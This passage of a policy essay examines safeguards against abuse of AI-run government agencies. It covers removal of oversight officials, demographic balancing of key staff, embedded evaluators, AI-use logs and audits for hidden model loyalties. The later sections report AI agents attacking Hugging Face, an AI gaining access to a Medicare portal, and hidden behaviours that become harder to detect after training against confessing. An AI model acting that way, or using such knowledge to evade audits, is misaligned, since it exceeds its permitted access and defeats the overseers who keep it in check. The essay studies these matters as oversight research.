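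Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (Government Executive, 2025) explains that he could have dismissed them again after giving Congress a month's notice. That month was supposed to give Congress time to object. In July 2026, 18 months after breaking the notice rule, Trump had faced no penalty in court, and the judge was still scheduling arguments about other remedies.

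The White House called the inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", and its lawyers argued that the limits on dismissing them were unconstitutional. It is reasonable to worry that an inspector whom no elected person can remove might also abuse the job. But the power to dismiss inspectors matters more when the same person picks their successors. Government Executive reports that the Senate confirmed a senior adviser to the veterans secretary as his department's inspector general. Trump also replaced the Education Department's acting inspector general, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation. The sequence doesn't prove a motive, but an inspector elsewhere could easily conclude that reporting obstruction puts their job at risk.

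*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general and his administration had held up money for the council that coordinates their work. According to *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026), cancelled reports and deleted web pages have reduced oversight further.

### One member and four empty seats

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, lost its quorum in the same week. On 21 January 2025 a White House official emailed two of its Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They refused and Trump dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The Democratic chair was already due to leave, so one Republican remained. The Record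 reports that the board could then not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work members had already approved.

Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's phone-records violations in 2009, ruled in May 2025 that the president needed a good reason to remove the two members. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order in July, later postponed the case until the Supreme Court had ruled in a related one, and heard arguments only in November 2026. Under the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten could stay until January 2026 at the latest. Because of the delay, Felten has lost his seat even if the judges eventually decide he was right.

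The privacy board members' case is harder because Congress never expressly protected them from dismissal. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that their lawyer has to infer protection from two changes to the law. Congress moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a clause saying that members served at the president's pleasure. A legislature that wants to protect the reviewers of an operating agency should at least say so in the statute.

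The dismissals left one Republican and four empty seats, which didn't break the board's party-balance rule because the rule only limits each party to three members. A demographic cap could fail in the same way. Suppose no group may hold more than half of an agency's eight key posts. A director could comply by filling four posts with members of group A and leaving the other four empty, but everyone still able to run the models would then belong to A. A minimum share would prevent this, provided the agency couldn't act until it had filled the required posts.

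Requiring another body to approve a dismissal may not help if that body's members can be removed too. Congress required an advisory board's approval to remove the director of Voice of America, the state-funded broadcaster. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the government removed him without that approval, when the board had no quorum because its members had been removed. The D.C. Circuit unanimously refused to let the dismissal take effect during the appeal. This is more encouraging than the inspectors' case, and it suggests that courts give stronger protection when a law requires consent to a dismissal than when it requires only notice.

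### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The case that delayed the others concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress gave its five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed both remaining Democrats because they didn't fit his priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent on which dozens of independent agencies had relied.

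Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who can't be responsible for subordinates he has no power to remove. If one person is in charge, the public knows whom to punish. This serious argument for unified control works well for a president's visible decisions but much less well for secret ones, because voters can't punish a president for reading candidates' messages if nobody tells them.

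Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had turned a duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The same report says the ruling effectively ends the requirement for a bipartisan FTC. The statute still limits how many commissioners can come from each party, but the president can dismiss the other party's commissioners and need not replace them. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the dismissals left two commissioners, both Republicans.

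The court left several questions open. It suggested the Federal Reserve, the central bank, might be different because of its history. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it let a Federal Reserve governor keep her job while she fights her dismissal. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection, but according to the National Law Review, the court has not finally settled the point. The court also said some offices may carry no executive power.

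Because of this last exception, anyone designing a reviewing agency may have to choose between giving it strong powers and protecting its members from removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists issuing binding regulations, deciding cases and suing in the government's name as powers that make an agency executive. A board that only inspects and reports has a better claim to protection for its members, and the privacy board may yet win on that ground. A board that can suspend the operating agency's work looks more executive, though it would be acting against another public body instead of a private company, and the court hasn't ruled on that situation.

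Reviewers who answer to the same president can also all fail to report the same abuses, even if they use different logs and visit on different days. Suppose that one in four serious abuses comes from the president, and that the head of every reviewing agency would rather suppress such a finding than lose the job. The public would then learn of at most 75% of the abuses, however many agencies took part. Dismissing the first agency head to report would probably be enough to silence the others. Complete silence is an extreme case, since some might report anyway or resign in protest, as in the Saturday Night Massacre.

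### Can the president reach the administrators too?

*Slaughter* concerned agency leaders, while balancing a key team relies on administrators further down. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thinks the ruling's language is broad enough to give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. Judges haven't generally gone that far. In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the administration couldn't use the president's constitutional powers to bypass civil service law, according to Wagner's *Judge* (2026). An appeals court was due to consider the dismissal of two immigration judges that autumn, and the case could have significant implications for other federal workers, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026).

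Intelligence staff are a closer comparison. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence tried to dismiss 19 career officers, many of whom were on temporary assignment to diversity programmes when Trump ordered agencies to end them. Neither agency accused the officers of misconduct or poor work. RadarOnline's *Trump Administration Suffers Major Court Blow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an appeals court ruled two to one that the agencies must first follow their own regulations, which let the officers appeal and seek other posts. The dissenting judge argued that Congress had given intelligence chiefs "unfettered discretion" over dismissals, according to Blaze News' *No slaughter for the CIA's DEI office* (2026).

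The officers won time, which could help an administrator who has just refused to search the candidates' messages. But they remained on leave, and an administrator on leave can't refuse anything further. An agency can also rewrite its own regulations, so these protections are safer in a statute.

### Is demographic balancing legal?

American courts would probably strike down a racial or ethnic quota for a key team. Under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, a government that classifies people by race must show that it has a compelling reason and no less discriminatory way to achieve its aim. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina failed this test. It found that the universities' aims, such as training future leaders, were too vague to measure and that their programmes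 had no clear end. The court said its precedents had accepted only two compelling reasons outside admissions: remedying specific illegal discrimination and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

Preventing a takeover of AI infrastructure sounds at least as important as preventing a riot, but it would be difficult to show that an ethnic quota would prevent one. The safeguard assumes that members of B are more likely to refuse because they belong to B, and the court objected to inferring how a person thinks from their race in this way. The mixed evidence from Chicago and San Diego would be a poor defence of the quota.

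The court left military academies out of its ruling because they might have distinct interests. In December 2024 a federal judge accepted the Naval Academy's argument that a diverse officer corps served national security, but the academy abandoned its policy the following year. An operating agency could make a similar argument, but it would need a government willing to defend that argument. Trump's executive orders of 20 and 21 January 2025 directed agencies to close diversity offices and programmes, and revoked a 1965 order that had required affirmative action by federal contractors. A later president could reverse these orders as quickly as Trump issued them, so an agency's internal diversity policy gives little lasting protection.

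Sex-based rules face a slightly easier test, but the government still needs an "exceedingly persuasive justification" and can't rely on generalisations about men and women. In January 2024 a federal judge struck down a rule that reserved half the elected seats on Iowa's judicial nominating commission for each sex, finding that the state hadn't justified it as a remedy for discrimination. Iowa's legislature repealed a wider gender-balance rule for state boards later that year. A religious quota for federal posts would also conflict with the Constitution's ban on religious tests for public office.

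Balancing by region or party is much easier. Each Federal Reserve governor must come from a different one of the bank's twelve districts, and many boards cap how many members can belong to one party. The Supreme Court has never decided whether party caps are constitutional. In 2020 it restored Delaware's party limit for judges because the lawyer challenging it had no standing to sue. Party rules are lawful mainly for boards, since the government generally can't hire ordinary civil servants by party. A regional rule could also cover the administrators, and region was one of the traits most relevant to the invented spying agency.

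European law allows more demographic balancing, especially by sex, but limits automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that always favoured an equally qualified woman where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar German rule because an equally qualified man could still be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a professorship to a woman over a better-qualified man.

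The EU's 2022 directive on company boards gave large listed companies until 30 June 2026 to fill 40% of non-executive director positions, or 33% of all director positions, with members of the underrepresented sex. Companies below the target must prefer candidates of that sex when candidates are equally qualified, with exceptions for individual circumstances. The directive doesn't cover public agencies, and a board could meet a target for its whole membership even if everyone with real power were a man.

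EU law permits measures to offset disadvantage linked to religion or ethnicity, but a fixed hiring quota is legally risky. The EU had to write an express exemption into its 2000 employment directive so that Northern Ireland's police could use their half-and-half recruitment rule. Member states can go further in how they form governments. Belgium's constitution requires equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister.

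| Trait | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Very unlikely to survive in court | Measures against disadvantage; fixed hiring quotas doubtful |
| Sex | Needs unusually strong justification | Preference between equally qualified people, with individual exceptions |
| Religion | No religious test for federal office | Similar to ethnicity; Northern Ireland's police had an exemption |
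| Region | Usually lawful | Usually lawful, but EU institutions can't reserve posts by nationality |
| Party | Common on boards; mostly unlawful for ordinary staff | Depends mainly on national law |

Drawing reviewers by lot from everyone qualified, without demographic categories, would avoid most of these problems in both places.

### Objections of principle

A rule can be legal and still be unfair. Suppose an engineer has spent fifteen years learning to secure large computing centres and comes first in the competition for a key post, but loses it because she was born in the north. She has done nothing wrong, yet the state passes her over to prevent an abuse that may never happen, assuming that people from the south would behave better. In Bosnia, for example, the constitution shares the presidency among a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb, so Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is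 Jewish, couldn't stand for it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour in 2009, but Bosnia still hadn't changed the rule fifteen years later.

Defenders of quotas can reply that nobody has a right to hold a dangerous power alone, and that governments already exclude able people from sensitive jobs, for example because a close relative works in the same chain of command. The comparison is imperfect because those exclusions depend on a particular relationship, while quotas exclude people because of the group they were born into. A preference between equally qualified candidates would be easier to defend but might change few appointments. The objection seems strongest against quotas for an entire staff, which would affect thousands of people and do little to change the key team.

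Balancing could also leave the agency with less expertise. If twelve people are qualified for eight posts, nine from A and three from B, an even split leaves one post empty while five qualified members of A go elsewhere. The agency might then reduce the risk of a rare catastrophe but make more ordinary mistakes every week. Training more people would help, but slowly. A better response is to require the strictest balance on the overseeing body, where members can rely on technical staff, and to ask for only one or two members of B on the key team, since the first member of B makes the most difference.

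Quotas may harden the divisions they are supposed to manage. The agency has to record who belongs to which group, and ambitious people gain a reason to present themselves as their group's representative. Lebanon divides its highest offices among religious communities and has held no official census since 1932, partly because new figures would threaten the existing shares. Samii's findings from Burundi offer some evidence against this concern, since serving in a balanced army didn't seem to make soldiers' ethnicity more important to them. Quotas also risk less harm where groups already distrust one another, but creating one around a division that matters little in politics seems unwise.

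The objection most specific to AI is that balancing could become a pretext for political control. A government might declare a company's engineers unrepresentative, nationalise its computing centres and replace independent people with compliant members of the favoured groups. Burundi's ethnic cap allowed similar replacements in the army. The government would also define the groups, so it could choose a definition that removed the people it disliked. The dismissal of the 19 intelligence officers suggests that a campaign against diversity programmes can also push out career staff who have done nothing wrong. A balancing rule would be less useful as a pretext if it applied only to new vacancies, gave nobody a reason to dismiss existing staff, and left the definition of the groups to someone other than the government in power.

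### Making the safeguards harder to remove

Constitutional provisions are the hardest to repeal. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and after *Slaughter* only an amendment or a change of mind by the court could restore protection for commissioners like those at the FTC. But Bosnia's experience shows the harm a bad rule can do when it is this hard to change. A constitution is also a poor place to list an agency's key posts, because they can change with the software. It would be more sensible for the constitution to establish an independent reviewing body and leave the list to ordinary law.

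Long fixed terms work only if the president can't end them early. Suppose a five-member board has ten-year terms and one seat opens every two years. A president would normally appoint two members in a four-year term and would need a second term to appoint a majority. If the president can dismiss members at will, he or she could appoint a majority almost immediately.

Long terms also protect bad appointees. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, serves a single 15-year term. Gene Dodaro left at the end of 2025, and in November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, whose spending decisions GAO investigates. Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To 'Ram Through' His Ally* (2026), from a left-leaning news site, reports that Democrats on the panel that recommends candidates said Republican leaders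 had given them less than 24 hours to submit names. PJ Media's *Ueland Nomination Will Test Whether Republicans Have It In Them* (2026), from a conservative site, calls the nomination standard procedure for filling a vacancy. The long term is meant to protect GAO from presidents, but if the Senate confirms Ueland, it could keep a president's ally in charge until 2041. Congress can remove GAO's head sooner by a joint resolution, which requires the president's signature or a veto override. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) cites an analyst who thinks Democrats could do this in 2029 if they controlled both Congress and the presidency.

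Having different branches appoint officials would make a single loyalist less valuable, but the US Constitution limits how far this can go. Congress can't appoint officials who exercise executive power. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't give such power to the head of GAO either, because Congress can remove him. GAO could therefore inspect an operating agency and report on it, but probably couldn't switch anything off. Courts can appoint some lower-ranking officials, so judges might lawfully choose part of a key team. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* leaves it unclear whether the president could dismiss these officials directly. Countries with different constitutions would have more room to divide appointments among the legislature, courts and regions.

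Automatic expiry may be the most useful protection against empty posts, provided the agency's power expires rather than the safeguard. When the privacy board lost its quorum, the reviews stopped but the surveillance continued, so the government lost little by going without a working board. If permission to search citizens' messages instead ended every 90 days unless a balanced board renewed it, a president who emptied the board would lose the searches too.

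Existing American rules contain parts of this design. Some boards can't act without a quorum, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require supermajority votes. If a five-member board needed four votes to act and the president's party held three seats, the party would need at least one opponent's vote. But opponents could paralyse the agency by refusing to confirm members or to vote. Limiting the four-vote requirement to unusual uses would reduce the damage.

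A determined leader with a cooperative legislature and patient lawyers could probably get past all of these safeguards. The case for having them anyway rests on Davidson and colleagues' suspicion that many would-be usurpers are opportunists, who wouldn't begin by removing safeguards. Suppose, as a made-up example, that five leaders would misuse an operating agency if it were easy. A removable safeguard could cut the number of abusers from five to one if four of them are opportunists, but only to four if one is. Nobody knows what share are opportunists, and a leader may start as one and become more determined after getting away with some abuse.

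Deterrence also requires that removing the safeguard be slow, be public or have consequences for whoever does it. Trump's dismissal of the inspectors general was public, but it was quick and the courts imposed no penalty. The notice rule would have been a better obstacle if the law had kept inspectors in their posts, with their access intact, for the full 30 days. Even then, one president might leave a review board empty for budgetary or ideological reasons, with no plan to abuse the agency, and the next could abuse it without having to remove any safeguard.

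## Do the safeguards hold when AI does the staff's work?

A president could also defeat demographic balancing without dismissing anyone or repealing a rule, because balancing protects the public only while people do the work. If AI takes over most of the administrators' jobs, an agency could meet its quota and still have too few people to stop an improper order.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people, who may refuse particular orders, and it can't do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. AI could weaken both limits without anybody planning it. Governments will want to automate because rival states are doing so and because software may cost less than officials. They will also like that AI officials,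 if they stay under control, don't take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction, even though demographic balancing relies on those convictions.

Davidson and colleagues are more concerned about a leader who deliberately uses loyal AI systems to replace employees who might refuse or report an order. They think this would be especially dangerous in bodies set up to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. A reviewing agency would be one of these bodies. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, in which military commanders refused orders and probably prevented something worse.

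Automation removes a check that was never very reliable, as the silence about misconduct in Chicago's mixed police force suggests. AI could even be stricter than the people it replaces. A model that its developers had trained to refuse searches of opposition candidates would refuse at any hour, and it would have no career to lose by refusing. But somebody has to decide what the model refuses, and an agency's leaders will want to make that decision themselves.

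### A key team of two

In the invented key team of eight, an even mix of the two groups cut the chance that nobody refused an improper order from 0.66 to 0.11. If software takes over six of the eight jobs and carries out every order it receives, only two people are left who could refuse. With one from each group, the chance that neither refuses is 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. If both come from group A, it is 0.95², or 0.90.

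| People left in the key team | All from group A | Half from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mixing still helps when two people are left, but a balanced pair is a weaker obstacle than a team of eight with only one member of B, where the chance was 0.42. With one person left, mixing is impossible, and the chance is 0.95 or 0.60 depending on which group holds the post. A balancing rule would then turn into a dispute over who runs the agency.

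Software that sometimes refuses improper orders limits the director less than human staff who refuse equally often. If eight administrators each refused an improper order one time in five, independently, all eight would comply only 17% of the time. Eight copies of one model would tend to respond alike because they share the same training, so if that model refused one improper order in five, the director would still succeed about 80% of the time.

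### How much of the work does AI do now?

The best evidence comes from AI companies, and much of it is self-reported. Anthropic itself produced the figure of 26% for AI's share of its research in August 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees put little effort into their answers, which were collected in informal polls, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

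METR's own estimate is more cautious. After an eleven-week review, it concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

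For balancing, the more important finding is that human researchers still control the work and mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic therefore still has people who could refuse. The speed of research is also a poor guide to how many administrators a computing centre needs. An agency might automate granting permissions well before a company automates research, since permissions mostly follow written rules.

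### How long problems stayed hidden in 2026

Faster AI development also leaves reviewers less time, and an attack in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how much they need. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. Hugging Face was able to raise the alarm before OpenAI knew it was responsible, which the targets of secret surveillance couldn't do.

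ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the breach prompted a series of admissions about other incidents, including the hacking of an Australian government website. A company's AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The government received a report of this on 10 September, 84 days later, which is twice the length of a six-week operation before an election. The dates don't show how much of the delay came before the company noticed the access and how much came after.

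These company systems acted in ways their developers hadn't intended, and nobody was using them to seize power. A director who was doing so would try harder to hide it, so the delays would probably be longer.

Reviews that a company invites can be slow too. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 113 days after that date. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic may have heard METR's view sooner, but by the time the public did, the company had, according to The Indian Express, finished training at least two newer models.

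### What reviewers must be able to see

Extra time helps inspectors little without access. In 2025 Marks and co-authors tested auditors on a model with a hidden objective. According to Davidson and colleagues' summary, every team with access to the training data identified the objective, but a team that could only question the finished model did not. One failed team is weak evidence, but it suggests that inspectors with only a customer's access to an agency's models would probably miss a secret loyalty. Training data wouldn't help them find the spying operation, though, because an ordinary model could carry it out.

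Participants in a test can also have very little control over it, as Adan and colleagues show in their November 2026 paper. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenyan researchers built new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that evaluators need control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity. They also cite research on how people who depend on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could put their future access at risk, even if nobody censors them.

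Publication may be the hardest of these to grant in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that full publication would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An operating agency could make the same argument about foreign rivals, and would often be right. A legislative committee with security clearance could read the unredacted version, so that the agency would at least not be alone in judging what it keeps secret.

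### Evaluators who work on site

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". An outside evaluator working alongside staff could partly replace the colleague who overhears that something odd is going on. Scheduled inspections rarely uncover this kind of information.

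Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to this kind of commercial tie. Gujarat's pollution auditors had the same weakness, because they had commercial ties to the companies they audited.

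In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but unlike those examiners, METR has no legal authority behind its access and is there at Anthropic's invitation.

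OpenAI announced a narrower scheme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

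Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats its right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. One limit, reported by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the spying example, suppose an administrator tells an evaluator over lunch that the director is reading the candidates' messages. Under the same terms, the evaluator would need separate evidence or the agency's confirmation to publish this. If the agency refused to confirm it, the evaluator could at least disclose the refusal, which might be alarming enough to start an investigation.

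On-site evaluators also assume that employees will talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if they are wrong, colleagues who believe them may avoid talking to evaluators.

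The larger gap is in what the evaluators look for. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that obeyed the director's order to search the candidates' messages would pass that test. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to what an operating agency would need, because METR can publish assessments of the company's practices as well as its models.

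### Other substitutes for the missing people

An administrator who receives an improper order may later testify about it, even if she carried it out. If AI does her work, continuous logs could provide that evidence instead. Forethought wants the law to require comprehensive logs of government AI use, treat them as official records, and require automatic warnings to courts or congressional committees about suspicious activity. AI systems write out much of their reasoning as they work, so they might leave better records than officials do. Warnings could also arrive within minutes instead of at the next inspection.

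This requires somebody with time to read the warnings, as well as complete records that the director can't edit. If an agency runs a million AI jobs a day and its filter wrongly flags one in 10,000, there will be 100 false alarms a day. If the filter also flags five of the director's searches, and inspectors check 20 of the 105 alarms at random, they have about a two in three chance of picking at least one of those searches that day. They would probably find a search that runs for weeks, if they recognise what they are reading. But as Davidson and colleagues point out, reviewing logs afterwards helps mainly when the misuse takes many steps. Suspending a regional government's accounts might take only one step.

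AI tools could replace the junior inspectors who would otherwise do the reading, and reviewers have already tried this. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They conceded in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, described the results as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

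*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic test. The researchers built 56 language models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and an AI investigator that tried to uncover them. The investigator's success varied greatly with how they had trained the behaviour into a model. Behaviours were easier to find when the training used synthetic documents rather than demonstrations, and harder to find after additional training against confessing. Success with one training method would therefore be weak evidence that an investigator could find a loyalty trained in by another. Reviewers also need tools from outside the operating agency, because a flaw in the agency's models could otherwise affect the inspection too.

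Requiring several officials to approve a sensitive use brings back people who can refuse. The agency could keep four or eight approvers no matter how much other work it automated, so the upper rows of the key-team table would apply again. Davidson and colleagues suggest more sign-offs for AI research projects that use a lot of computing power. A threshold based on computing power suits attempts to build a secretly loyal model, but it would miss a search of 50 candidates' messages, which needs little of it.

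The approval safeguard also depends on officials understanding what they approve. An official with 200 requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each and will probably rely on an AI summary. If the summaries made members of B as compliant as members of A, a balanced pair would pass an improper order with probability 0.90 instead of 0.57. Requiring approval only for unusual uses would give officials more time for each request.

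Models from independent suppliers are meant to replace the colleague who sees an order differently. If each model refuses an improper order one time in five, the director's chance of success falls from 0.80 with one model to 0.64 with two that must both comply. This holds only if the models refuse independently. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Sydney's online fame put it into the training data for later models, and models from other suppliers now take on that personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and had no hidden loyalty, but the case suggests that models from separate companies can share traits nobody chose.

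Suppliers may also know little about how a government uses their models, since contracts often forbid them to retain any data, as Forethought notes. A single national project would leave the government with no independent supplier.

### What balancing can still do

In a heavily automated agency, the people who hold approval rights and the people who write the models' rules have power over an improper order. Demographic balancing could apply to both. For approvals, it could require one signature from each demographic group for any unusual use, as with the balanced pair in the example.

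The people who write the AI's rules may matter more than the staff. AI companies already write documents that describe how their models should behave, then train the models to follow them. Davidson and colleagues propose that government models should follow the law and serve no partisan interest. Those two rules leave a lot to interpret, such as whether reading a candidate's messages counts as security work. If a board of six wrote the agency's rules, with three members from each group and four votes needed for any change, neither group could settle such questions alone.

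Balancing the board relies much less on individual courage than balancing the operators did. An administrator who refuses an order defies a superior, perhaps alone and in secret, while a board member who votes against a clause is doing her ordinary job. The party-line voting at the Federal Communications Commission suggests that people with different loyalties would vote differently. Because the clause would govern every copy of the model, it could do a great deal of good or harm.

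A balanced board would not limit a director who could use a version of the model without the rules. Davidson and colleagues would require several people's permission for access to any unrestricted model, and would have different teams write the rules, turn them into training data and train the model. The people who could retrain or unlock a model would become the key team, so a balancing rule would have to cover them too.

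The board also could not be sure that a model would follow its rules in a new situation. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make sure that test results are informative beyond the settings tested. A model also usually has less information than a human official about the circumstances of an order, which makes it easier to deceive.

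Board members may rely on AI as well. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians may increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. If a balanced board took such advice from the agency's own models, all six members would get their understanding of each clause from the same source, even if they disagreed about every one.
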